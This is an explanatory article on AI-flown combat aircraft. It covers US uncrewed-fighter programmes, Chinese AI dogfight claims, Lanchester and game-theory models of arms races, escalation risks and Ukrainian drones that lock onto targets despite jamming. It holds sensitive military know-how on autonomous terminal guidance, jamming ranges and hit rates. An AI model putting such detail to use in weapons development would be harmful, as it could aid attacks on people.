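The Air Force uses separate contracts to buy the aircraft and the software that makes tactical decisions. The aircraft's maker supplies the flight controls, which keep the jet stable and within its limits. The tactical software, called mission autonomy, decides where the jet goes and what it does there. The two exchange data and commands through a standard government interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Saab's Gripen E separates its software in a similar way.

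Shield AI, which supplied one of the agents for the X-62A's dogfights, first flew its Hivemind software on the Fury in February 2026. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the software handled changes to its mission in flight. In a later test, the jet switched between Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice before landing (Shephard Media, *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*). This is good evidence that the interface works, at least for simple tasks.

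AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* reports that the Air Force has put six companies into a six-year pool for this software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also hold options for production. Competition may lower prices, and the Air Force can replace poor software without replacing the jet. Shield AI hopes crews will eventually fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day.

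One disadvantage is that an agent trained for one jet may fly another badly, because the two turn and accelerate differently. Each pairing of airframe and software therefore needs its own tests. Two airframes and six suppliers make 12 possible pairs, and every update may require repeating some of the tests. Wide use of one agent also creates a shared weakness. Human pilots don't all make the same mistake at once, but if an enemy finds a trick that fools the agent, it may work on every jet that carries the same version.

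### The tests of October 2026

In earlier CCA tests, the operator was mostly on the ground. In October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a piloted stealth fighter, directed a Fury from the air. ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot gave broad tactical instructions, which the Fury's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This is closer to how the Air Force wants to use such jets than ground control is. But Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software. An order to hold a position 20 kilometres ahead and an order to defend a piece of airspace are both broad, but the second requires far more from the software.

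On 26 October, Hivemind flew several CCAs as a group. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), a report in a Greek aviation magazine, says two Furies flew in formation over the Nevada test range and performed coordinated manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range. Shield AI's statement gave neither the number nor the model of the aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time*, which relayed an American report. The Greek account may be right about both, but the company hasn't confirmed them.

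Hivemind had coordinated aircraft before, when Shield AI flew two small Firejet drones together in 2024. The company's president said the number could just as well have been 4, 8, 16 or 32, but the flights don't support that claim. Two aircraft form one pair that has to avoid colliding and choose different targets, while 8 form 28 pairs and 32 form 496. Good software doesn't need to treat every pair separately, but it has more chances to fail with larger groups, and only flights or detailed simulations can show how often it does.

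A US Navy test on 11 December 2025 had a clearer tactical task. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes how Hivemind flew two target drones under the direction of a virtual F/A-18. The drones had to defend patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft moved in. The Navy's computers also simulated the enemy's sensors, missiles and tactics.

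### The argument from numbers

An uncrewed jet doesn't have to be as good as a piloted fighter to be worth buying, if an air force can afford enough of them. In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester gave a mathematical form to the advantage of numbers. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red aircraft still flying. Each Blue aircraft shoots down β Red aircraft per minute, and each Red aircraft shoots down ρ Blue ones. The losses are then

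dB/dt = −ρR and dR/dt = −βB.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

βB² − ρR² = constant.

Under Lanchester's square law, Blue beats Red if βB² is greater than ρR² at the start, where B and R are the sizes of the two forces and β and ρ are their quality. Doubling a force's quality doubles its strength, but doubling its numbers quadruples it, because a larger force both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

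If 20 Blue fighters meet 30 equally good Red ones, with β and ρ both set to 1, Blue's strength is 400 and Red's is 900. Red destroys all the Blue fighters and has about 22 (√500) of its own left.

In the next case, each of Blue's 20 fighters has two uncrewed jets that are a quarter as good at shooting down enemies. If Red can't tell the two kinds apart and spreads its fire evenly, the mixed force's strength is its total firepower times its number of aircraft. The firepower is 20 + 40 × ¼, or 30, and there are 60 aircraft, so the strength is 1,800. Blue wins with about 42 aircraft left, having lost 6 piloted fighters and 12 uncrewed jets.

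At $30 million each, the 40 uncrewed jets cost $1.2 billion, which would buy 12 more fighters at $100 million each. Blue would then have 32 fighters and a strength of 1,024. It would still win, but it would lose 21 of the 32. By the square law, the uncrewed jets are a much better use of the money.

The uncrewed jets would help even without missiles. With 40 unarmed decoys, Blue's firepower is 20 and its strength is 20 × 60, or 1,200, which is enough to win as long as Red keeps wasting shots on the decoys. If Red recognises them and attacks only the fighters, Blue loses exactly as it did without them. If the uncrewed jets are armed, Blue can win even when Red shoots at the piloted fighters first. Blue loses all 20 fighters and their pilots, but Red has only 10 aircraft left by then, and the 40 uncrewed jets can defeat those.

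### Why missile combat may not follow the square law

The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy all the time and switches to a new target as soon as the old one falls. If the battle breaks up into separate duels, Lanchester's linear law applies instead, and strength is quality times number. Blue's mixed force then has a strength of 20 + 10, or 30, equal to Red's, and the two sides wipe each other out. The 32 piloted fighters would narrowly beat Red. The better purchase therefore depends on whether a large group has the sensors, data links and coordination to use all its weapons at once.

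Aircraft also run out of missiles. The bay planned for the next version of the Ghost Bat has room for one missile the size of an AIM-120. Suppose each of Blue's 40 uncrewed jets has one missile, they all survive long enough to fire, and half of the missiles hit. If the jets spread their missiles as evenly as possible across the 30 Red fighters, they can expect to shoot down 17 or 18. If each jet picks a target at random, the expected number falls to about 15, because some Red aircraft are targeted by several missiles and others by none. The jets then have nothing left to fire, whereas Lanchester's equations assume they keep shooting until the end.

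Lanchester's law also leaves out surprise, since it applies to two sides that can see each other from the start. A small force that detects a larger one first may destroy much of it before it can fire back. Extra uncrewed jets could help a force achieve surprise by searching from several directions and letting the piloted fighters keep their radars off. But they can also give away the group's position if they are easier to detect than the piloted fighters.

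More aircraft would still bring Blue more missiles and sensors, and would give Red more targets to deal with. The square law probably exaggerates the benefit. An enemy can also buy more aircraft, and China is developing its own uncrewed fighters.

### War games, range and jamming

The Mitchell Institute, a think tank attached to the Air & Space Forces Association, tried out the idea in a war game in 2023. Its teams of experts planned an air campaign against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They favoured large numbers of cheaper uncrewed aircraft over a few very capable ones. They sent the uncrewed aircraft ahead to find targets, jam radars, draw fire and launch missiles, so that Chinese forces would be in disorder when the piloted aircraft arrived.

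The result is useful evidence of how experienced planners would use such aircraft, but not strong evidence that the aircraft would succeed, because the organisers of a war game decide beforehand how far each one can fly and how well it works. The association also supports a larger Air Force. Most of the practical objections to uncrewed jets are about whether the assumptions about range and performance are true.

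Range is a serious problem in the Pacific. The Air Force has published a combat radius of more than 700 nautical miles, or about 1,300 kilometres, for both CCA designs, but Taiwan is about 2,700 kilometres from the American base on Guam. A CCA would need to refuel in the air or fly from a much closer base, such as one on Okinawa, where Chinese missiles could destroy it on the ground.

The Air Force's answer is to spread its aircraft over many small airfields. In July 2026 it practised this with Furies at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that crews refuelled the jets, loaded inert missiles and flew the jets again over several days. Uncrewed jets still need mechanics, fuel and missiles, and dispersal means moving all of them to more places. The Air Force collected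 data on the exercise. The most useful figures would be how many people each jet needs and how soon it can fly again, because a jet that flies twice a day does the work of two that fly once. They would be a better guide to the value of a fleet of 500 than another missile shot at a digital target.

An enemy could disarm the jet without shooting it down by jamming its link to the person who approves its attacks. The software could still fly the jet, avoid threats and use it as a decoy, but under the Air Force's rule it couldn't fire. A nearby pilot is harder to cut off than a distant operator on the ground because the signal has less distance to cover, which is one reason to put control in the F-22. A commander could also approve targets before take-off, but if that approval covered a whole class of aircraft, the jet would become an autonomous weapon system.

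The nearby pilot also has to fly her own aircraft. Suppose she directs two uncrewed jets, as in Kendall's original plan, and each reports two contacts that the other has not detected. If she needs 10 seconds to check each contact, she spends 40 seconds on approvals. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, the enemy comes 24 kilometres nearer in that time, and she may have to evade a missile herself. Software could save time by grouping the contacts and sorting them by urgency, but she would then rely more on it to do so correctly. In the October flight, the F-22 pilot directed only one jet and faced no real enemy.

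## China's trials and the reasoning behind an arms race

China, the enemy in the Mitchell Institute's war game, is developing AI agents that can fight and uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters, as the United States is. It discloses much less about them, mostly through army newspapers, research journals and state television. Outsiders can rarely check these reports.

### Pilots who lost in the simulator

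In June 2021 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), reported that software had been beating fighter pilots in simulated dogfights. The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* relays an English retelling of the story from Global Times, a state newspaper. Fang Guoyu, a pilot who had done well in a recent live exercise, said the software was easy to beat at first but improved by learning from the data from each session. He once beat it narrowly with a carefully planned tactic, and in the next session it used the same tactic to beat him. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the PLA Daily report said that Fang could not defeat it in the end.

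These accounts give no score or number of fights, and don't explain how the software learned. An agent trained by reinforcement learning normally needs a great many fights to learn a new tactic. Software that repeats a pilot's tactic after one session may have stored and replayed his manoeuvres, or the engineers may have added them by hand. As The War Zone points out, it is striking that an official newspaper published a top pilot's defeat. That makes the story a little more credible, though the newspaper was also praising a Chinese product. Schneier (2021), in *AI-Piloted Fighter Jets*, quotes analysts at Georgetown University who found the claims plausible, since Falco had beaten Banger the year before. They also noted that the Chinese system appeared to be only a training aid for human pilots.

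### Ninety seconds between two small drones

In early 2023, a team led by Huang Jiangtao at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a PLA institute, made the stronger claim that its agent had won a dogfight in the air. The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes two small fixed-wing drones, one flown by an agent on board and the other by a person on the ground. The human pilot made the first move, but the agent countered it and got behind him. He dived to lure the agent into crashing, but it waited for him to pull up. He then slowed suddenly and changed course to make the agent overshoot, but that also failed. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because he could not get away from the agent.

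The human in this fight was at a disadvantage because he flew his aircraft remotely. A remote pilot sees the fight late, through a camera or on a screen, and his commands take time to reach the aircraft. If the drone turns at 60 degrees per second and the picture and command together take a quarter of a second, the nose moves 15 degrees before his correction takes effect, even if he reacts instantly. He also can't turn his head to follow an enemy behind him or feel how hard the aircraft is turning. The agent was on board and had none of these problems. The result therefore shows that the software could fly a real aircraft and react sensibly to an opponent, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do against a pilot in a cockpit.

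The report describes only one fight, and the team did not say when it took place. The report appears to be based on *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which the journal received on 8 October 2022. If so, the fight took place before ACE's agents first flew the X-62A that December, and about a year before they flew against a piloted F-16. But a crash between two small drones costs little and kills nobody, so the Chinese team could skip most of the safety work the Americans had to do.

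The agent ran on a small commercial computer, an Nvidia Jetson TX2, and made 1,000 decisions per second. That rate is weak evidence of skill, since Falco won the 2020 contest making about ten per second. Huang's team also said the agent could fly almost any Chinese fighter because its decisions did not depend on a particular aircraft's hardware, but they reported no flight in a fighter.

The South China Morning Post also reported the same centre's claim that its software learns thousands of times faster than comparable American technology. The claim is based on a comparison of 800,000 training simulations with four billion for Heron's agent, and its source is probably *Intelligent air combat decision making and simulation based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The two numbers may not count the same thing, because Heron's simulations were probably single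 moments of a fight. If each Chinese simulation was a whole five-minute fight with ten decisions per second, 800,000 of them would contain 2.4 billion moments, and most of the advantage would disappear.

### Later wins in simulation

A more detailed Chinese result came in September 2025 from a university in Xi'an, an aircraft design laboratory and a PLA unit. *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning* (2025) describes an agent trained by self-play and a curriculum, as Lockheed's was in 2020, with extra rewards for trying unfamiliar moves. Its network has a memory, so it can respond to earlier events in the fight as well as the current situation. The agent won more than 75 percent of its simulated fights against humans, but that rate is hard to interpret without the number of fights and the pilots' experience. The team used an F-16 model because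 its aerodynamic data are public, so the agent would need retraining to fly a Chinese jet.

Other claims are stronger but have less evidence behind them. The Star's *China's red-eye AI just killed human pilots' last hope to win* (2025) reports on researchers who combined an infrared camera with software that predicts an aircraft's next move from small movements of its wings and tail. They said this could leave a fighter such as the F-15 virtually defenceless. The idea has some physical basis, because a pilot moves the control surfaces before the aircraft turns. But at two kilometres, a tail surface two metres across spans only about 0.06 degrees of the camera's view, and the software would have to detect a slight tilt in it while both aircraft manoeuvred. Even a perfect prediction would give the attacker only a fraction of a second's warning.

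19FortyFive's *China Tested Drones Fighting Alongside a Stealth Fighter* describes a 2024 computer simulation in which China's J-20 stealth fighter lost 90 percent of its fights against the American F-22 when it flew alone, but won 95 percent with drones beside it. The researchers had deliberately given the J-20 the worse specifications. EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 ‘Defeats’ U.S. F-22 Raptor In Simulated Fight Between Stealth Fighters* describes a simulation of this kind by Zhang Dong's team at Northwestern Polytechnical University, set north of Taiwan. Lanchester's square law would predict a large gain when one side gets more aircraft and the other doesn't. The size of the gain depends on how well the researchers assumed the drones would see, shoot and communicate, and the simulation didn't test those assumptions in flight.

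### Uncrewed jets on parade and in formation

At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, trucks towed a new stealth drone. *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025), a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, links it to the FH-97, a series of drones designed to fly with piloted fighters. Earlier versions had air intakes on the sides, while this one has a single intake on top and looks much like the American YFQ-42A. The J-20S, a two-seat version of the J-20, led the fighters overhead. The person in its back seat is meant to control several drones with help from AI, so the pilot would not have to both fly and control drones, as an American F-22 pilot would.

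Aita thinks the new drone is very likely already in mass production, because a Chinese general said that the parade would include only equipment in active service. Many Western analysts had expected the FH-97 to enter service in large numbers no earlier than 2029. Displaying an aircraft on a truck doesn't show that the type can fly. The general's statement is the main evidence for the earlier date, and a government that wants to impress its rivals has a reason to exaggerate.

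There is better evidence for the GJ-11, a stealthy, uncrewed flying-wing jet. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released a video of one in formation with a J-20 and a J-16D, a jet that jams enemy electronics. UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to pilot training* reports that a year later state television showed a GJ-11 with a J-16 and, separately, with a J-20. Unless the footage is fake, the aircraft flies and can keep its place beside a fighter. The footage can't show whether software chose the jet's path, a person steered the jet by radio, or it followed a route loaded before take-off.

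The other disclosures of 2026 are about training. Halldale's *China Links Virtual and Real Fighter Training* (2026) reports that pilots on the ground now control virtual aircraft that join real jets in exercises. In November PLA Daily described a brigade in the south whose younger pilots practise in simulators with uncrewed wingmen, against waves of targets and electronic interference. According to a US Air Force research institute cited in Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026), Chinese units have been testing such tactics since at least 2024. One of them, a J-20 brigade at Wuhu, has practised breaking through enemy defences with piloted and uncrewed aircraft together. The training suggests that the PLA expects its pilots to use uncrewed jets before long. None of these accounts mentions an uncrewed Chinese jet firing a missile at another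 aircraft, as Kızılelma and the Ghost Bat have done.

### A game in which both countries deploy too early

American and Chinese planners each have to decide how to respond to the other's programme without seeing it clearly. Game theory can describe this problem simply. Suppose countries A and B can each put armed uncrewed jets into service now, with known faults, or wait three years to finish testing them. In the table, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

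| | B waits | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A deploys early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by deploying whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both deploy and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can lead two rational countries to deploy jets that they know are not ready.

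The result depends most on the payoff of 4 for deploying alone. Suppose early jets are so unreliable, or do so much harm to relations with allies, that deploying alone is worth only 2.5. Each country then prefers to wait if the other does. But if A expects B to deploy, A still gets 2 by deploying and only 1 by waiting, so A should wait only if it thinks the chance that B will wait is greater than two in three. To remove the incentive to deploy early altogether, the payoff for waiting alone must also rise above 2. Good air defences might do that, if they protect a country that has no uncrewed jets.

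The result can also change if the payoffs repeat each year. Suppose the numbers are yearly payoffs over ten years, and B copies A as soon as it can. If both wait, each gets 30. If A deploys first and B needs T years to catch up, A gets 4T + 2(10 − T), which exceeds 30 only if T is greater than five. A lead of five years or less is therefore not worth starting the race for, provided each side would notice the other's deployment and respond. Satellites can count jets on a runway, but they can't show what software the jets carry or whether a person must approve each shot.

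### The security dilemma

In the game, each country gains from getting ahead. A race can also start between countries that only want to be safe. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma. What one state does to protect itself makes others less secure, so they arm too, and the first state then feels less safe. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

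Uncrewed fighters do badly on Jervis's second test because the same aircraft can attack or defend. A jet that can fly 1,300 kilometres, find aircraft and fire at them can defend Taiwan or Okinawa, but it can also clear the way for bombers. The GJ-11 could protect the Chinese coast or support an invasion. The first test is harder to apply. Cheap jets may help an attacker, who can send them to places too dangerous for pilots, but they also let a defender replace losses and spread aircraft over many airfields.

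Aita's commentary is a small example of the dilemma. The parade may have been meant to deter the United States, but it led a Japanese defence researcher to warn that China was moving faster than expected and that Japan should take its progress seriously. If Japan buys more aircraft in response, Chinese planners will have to account for them.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The two-country game allows only two choices, deploy or wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead studies how much safety competitors give up. The competitors are teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, in a race where the winner takes everything and a mistake is a disaster for all.

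Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ. The team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

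Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know it, and e is 1. If the leader takes full precautions, its score is 0.5, and the follower can overtake it with any s below 0.7. To be secure, the leader has to cut its own s to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2, the most the follower could score with no precautions. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

If e is instead 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.9. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so it would value its own victory at less than 0.3. It values the leader's victory at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger is greatest when the race is close and the rivals are bitter.

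The model's most surprising result is that disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With e still at 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, each team has an even chance of winning if neither knows even its own capability. By cutting safety from 1 to 0.9, a team would raise its chance of winning to about 55 percent but reduce its chance of avoiding disaster to 90 percent. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.49, so both teams take full precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/2, so weaker teams take bigger risks. The leader in the example then has a safety of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own and 42 percent when both teams know both.

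Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more knowledge generally means more danger. But moving from private to shared knowledge can reduce the danger. If we halve both the enmity and the range of capabilities, the same three averages are 0 percent with total ignorance, 56 percent with private knowledge and 42 percent with shared knowledge. Total ignorance is safest in both cases, but no real air force is ignorant of its own aircraft. Extra competitors also increase the danger. With three teams in total ignorance and the original numbers, each team chooses a safety level of only two-thirds.

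Fighter programmes fit this model loosely. They have no finishing line and no single winner, and most faults in an aircraft hurt the side that built it. The model fits best where a fault could harm both sides, as when a jet fires by mistake and starts a war.

The historical evidence for the finding on information is also mixed. Around 1960, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. In the model, a leader who discovered such a large lead could slow down and take more care. But the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

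### What each side says about the other

American officials cite China when they ask for money and speed. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, warned that "China’s plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans", as The War Zone reported. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in numbers.

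The clearest evidence on the Chinese side comes from researchers. The 32 references in Zhang and colleagues' paper include DARPA's announcement of the 2020 final, a paper on Lockheed's agent and three Chinese articles about the ACE programme. *Operational Paradigm and Intelligent Decision-Making Architecture for Manned–Unmanned Cooperative Air Combat* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of fighting a new focus of military competition between major powers. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has told the PLA to make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies". It presents the system, which helps commanders choose targets and assign aircraft, as part of a growing race.

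The United States and China also spend on similar things. EurAsian Times' *J-20 “Defeats” F-22 Raptor Using Drones In Simulations!* cites a Georgetown study of AI contracts that their armed forces issued over eight months in 2020. More than a third of the known contracts were for uncrewed systems.

This is good evidence that each side watches the other, but weaker evidence that rivalry determines how fast their programmes move. Officials who want a larger budget have reason to mention a rival whether or not it influenced the plan. The American production contracts of June 2026 came four months ahead of schedule, but that could reflect fear of China, smooth test flights or a wish to keep the factories busy. Rivalry would be the better explanation if programmes sped up after news of a rival's success and slowed after news of its setbacks, but nobody has yet shown that for uncrewed fighters.

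### Is it a race?

Some specialists reject the term "arms race". Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its policy for autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that an arms race requires rivals to rapidly increase military spending in response to each other, and that spending on military AI was too small to qualify. The American plan to buy about a thousand uncrewed jets has since weakened that argument, but the programmes are still slow for an arms race. DARPA held its simulated contest in 2020, and the Air Force is aiming for 500 jets by 2032.

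The programmes also differ. Aita writes that the United States is cautiously improving quality while China puts numbers first. If he is right, they are preparing for different wars, since China would fight close to its own bases and the United States would have to cross an ocean. Both might also want uncrewed jets even if they had no rival, because pilots are expensive to train and painful to lose. But much of the worry remains despite Scharre's objection. He warned in the same article that countries afraid of falling behind could neglect testing. That can happen without a surge in spending.

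Another objection is that armed forces don't want weapons they can't trust. A jet that attacks its own side or crashes on take-off is worse than no jet, so commanders have a selfish reason to test. In the table, that risk lowers the payoff for deploying early. Chinese engineers appear to share the concern. *A survey of air combat artificial intelligence* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists uncertainty, safety and the difficulty of explaining an agent's decisions among the field's open problems.

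The objection is strong for faults that show up in peacetime. General Atomics, for example, stopped flying after its crash and corrected the autopilot. The objection is weaker for faults that appear only against a real enemy, because a commander can't see them in tests and may not know what he gives up by shortening the tests. The American missiles that failed in Vietnam had passed their tests. Buyers also compare a weapon with the alternative, so a jet that works 80 percent of the time may look attractive if war seems likely soon, even if they would reject it otherwise.

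Supporters of fast deployment say falling behind is itself dangerous. Suppose a government values conquering a territory at 100 and its expected losses from the war at 40. It gains from attacking if its chance of victory is above 40 percent. If the defender's new aircraft cut that chance from 50 to 30 percent, they prevent the war. Aita's analysis gives this argument some force, since he thinks an early advantage in numbers could help China in the first phase of an air battle. In the game, the danger of falling behind lowers the payoff for waiting alone and makes an offer to wait harder to accept.

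The argument depends on the new jets working and on the attacker believing that they work. It also applies to both sides, because the same aircraft would raise an attacker's chance of victory. Catching up is also risky, because if China expected its chance of victory to fall from 50 to 30 percent once the American fleet was complete, it would have a reason to attack before then. A defender can reduce that danger by building quietly or quickly, which brings back the problems of secrecy and haste, or by spending more on weapons that are of little use in an attack, such as ground-based air defences.

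### When machines escalate faster than leaders can act

The worst accident such a race could cause is a war that neither government chose. Suppose American and Chinese uncrewed jets patrol on either side of a line near Taiwan, and each may fire back if it detects a missile launch. A Chinese jet mistakes a flare or a false radar signal for a launch and fires. The American jet detects a real missile, fires at once and alerts the others. If each launch provokes two more within ten seconds, one mistaken shot becomes a wave of 64 after a minute. The jets would soon run out of missiles, but by then both governments would have lost aircraft and would have to assume a war had begun. The rules for firing back matter as much as the speed of the jets. If each launch provoked only one reply, and only half the time, the exchange would end after about two shots on average.

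Rare mistakes add up when encounters are frequent. With 20 encounters a day and a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistaken shot in each, the chance of at least one in a year is 52 percent. If a person had to approve every shot and caught nine out of ten mistakes, that chance would fall to 7 percent. A tired operator with ten seconds to decide might catch far fewer.

Something similar has already happened in finance. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, before prices largely recovered. American exchanges responded with stricter rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. They could do this because the same authorities governed all the traders, but no one has that authority over two opposing air forces.

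War games also provide some evidence. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a game set in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The players were experts and the systems were imaginary, so the game shows how the problem could arise but not how likely it is.

Uncrewed aircraft may also make it easier to stop a crisis, because nobody dies when one is shot down. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The strike would have been harder to cancel if a crew had died. But Trump had hours to decide, because no American weapon was set to fire back automatically. Leaders would have much less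 time if armed jets could retaliate automatically, and they could not call the jets back if jamming had cut the radio link.

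## Ukraine: how jamming removes the operator

In Ukraine, armed drones lose their radio links every day because both armies jam them. Both sides have responded by automating part of the operator's job on board the drone. Most of these drones are small and cheap and crash into targets on the ground, so they are a poor guide to dogfights. But they have faced a real enemy who adapts, and as far as is publicly known, no AI agent flying an F-16 or an uncrewed jet has done so.

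The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which usually has four rotors, a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot watches its video and steers it by radio into the target. The fullest account of how software is taking over from that pilot is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Kateryna Bondar based it on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers.

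### From a jammed link to an onboard lock

A jammer broadcasts radio noise on the frequencies the drone uses. It doesn't need much power, because it sits close to the drone's target and radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 250 metres from it, the jammer is 40 times closer. At equal power, the jammer's signal is 1,600 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone, and the drone can no longer pick out the pilot's commands.

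Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that distance, and the pilot can't correct its course while the signal is jammed. In that time, a truck driving at 36 kilometres per hour moves 100 to 150 metres.

The link can also fail without enemy jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones. CSIS reports that even a working link has delays of two to three seconds, long enough for the same truck to move another 20 to 30 metres.

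Terminal guidance lets a drone make its final approach without a link to its pilot. The pilot still flies the drone to the area and looks for a target. When he finds one, he flips a switch and the software draws a box around it. In a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target through the video while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps adjusting the box to the target's outline. In simple terms, if the box drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left until the box is back in place. The drone needs no radio commands or satellite navigation for this, so jamming them does not affect the final approach.

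The pilot has to lock on before the drone enters the jammed area, which is hard with a cheap camera. In a picture 640 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a six-metre truck 500 metres away would be only about five pixels long, which helps explain why these systems give the pilot a zoomed view. One widely used system, VGI-9, can also hold a steady height, speed and direction through a jammed area and return control to the pilot on the other side.

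Jamming also affects navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose new drone was obsolete within three months. The team then developed a system that navigates by camera when jammers block both radio and satellite signals.

Controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable is another remedy that keeps the pilot in control. In September 2025 Russian sources published footage of cheap Molniya-2 drones trailing such cables, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A jammer can't disrupt a signal inside a cable, although the cable limits how far the drone can fly. Jamming therefore makes radio control unreliable, but doesn't by itself force an army to give up human control.

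### Who chooses the target

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and the software only carries out the attack. That keeps a human in the loop, and under the American directive the drone would be semi-autonomous. If operators send a drone to an area to attack anything that matches a category in its software, such as "military truck", the drone is an autonomous weapon system.

Many long-range drones fit neither description, because they follow a planned route to a fixed place. Some Ukrainian models fly through more than 1,000 waypoints and compare the ground below with stored satellite images. CSIS found that the Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, still relied mainly on a person for its final approach.

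Terminal guidance can weaken the pilot's control over the attack. A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 20 metres per second takes 25 seconds to arrive. If soldiers surrender or a civilian car pulls up in that time, a pilot whose link has failed can't call off the attack. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes software that searches again for a target it has lost. If the software then locks on to a different truck, it has in effect chosen the target itself.

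### How many drones it takes to hit

The best published hit rates come from CSIS's interviews. The average number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, if each attempt has the same chance of success.

| Type of attack | Success rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most cheap FPV drones, flown by hand | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With autonomous navigation to the target | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

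CSIS says that one or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. A commander who wants to be 90 percent sure of at least one hit would need 15 drones at a success rate of 15 percent, but only two at 75 percent. The gain is much smaller for a unit with excellent pilots.

These rates are estimates, though several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. Some of the companies sell the modules, and CSIS gives no counts of attacks. A hit means only that the drone lands within what operators call a "reasonable" radius. It will probably hit a tank somewhere, but may miss the thin armour it must strike to destroy the tank.

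The Fourth Law's own claim is lower. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* quotes the company's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, as saying in September 2025 that the module made strikes two to four times as effective. Moving targets were a particular problem. CSIS's sources said VGI-9 could hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres per hour, but the subtitle of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says Ukraine's AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks.

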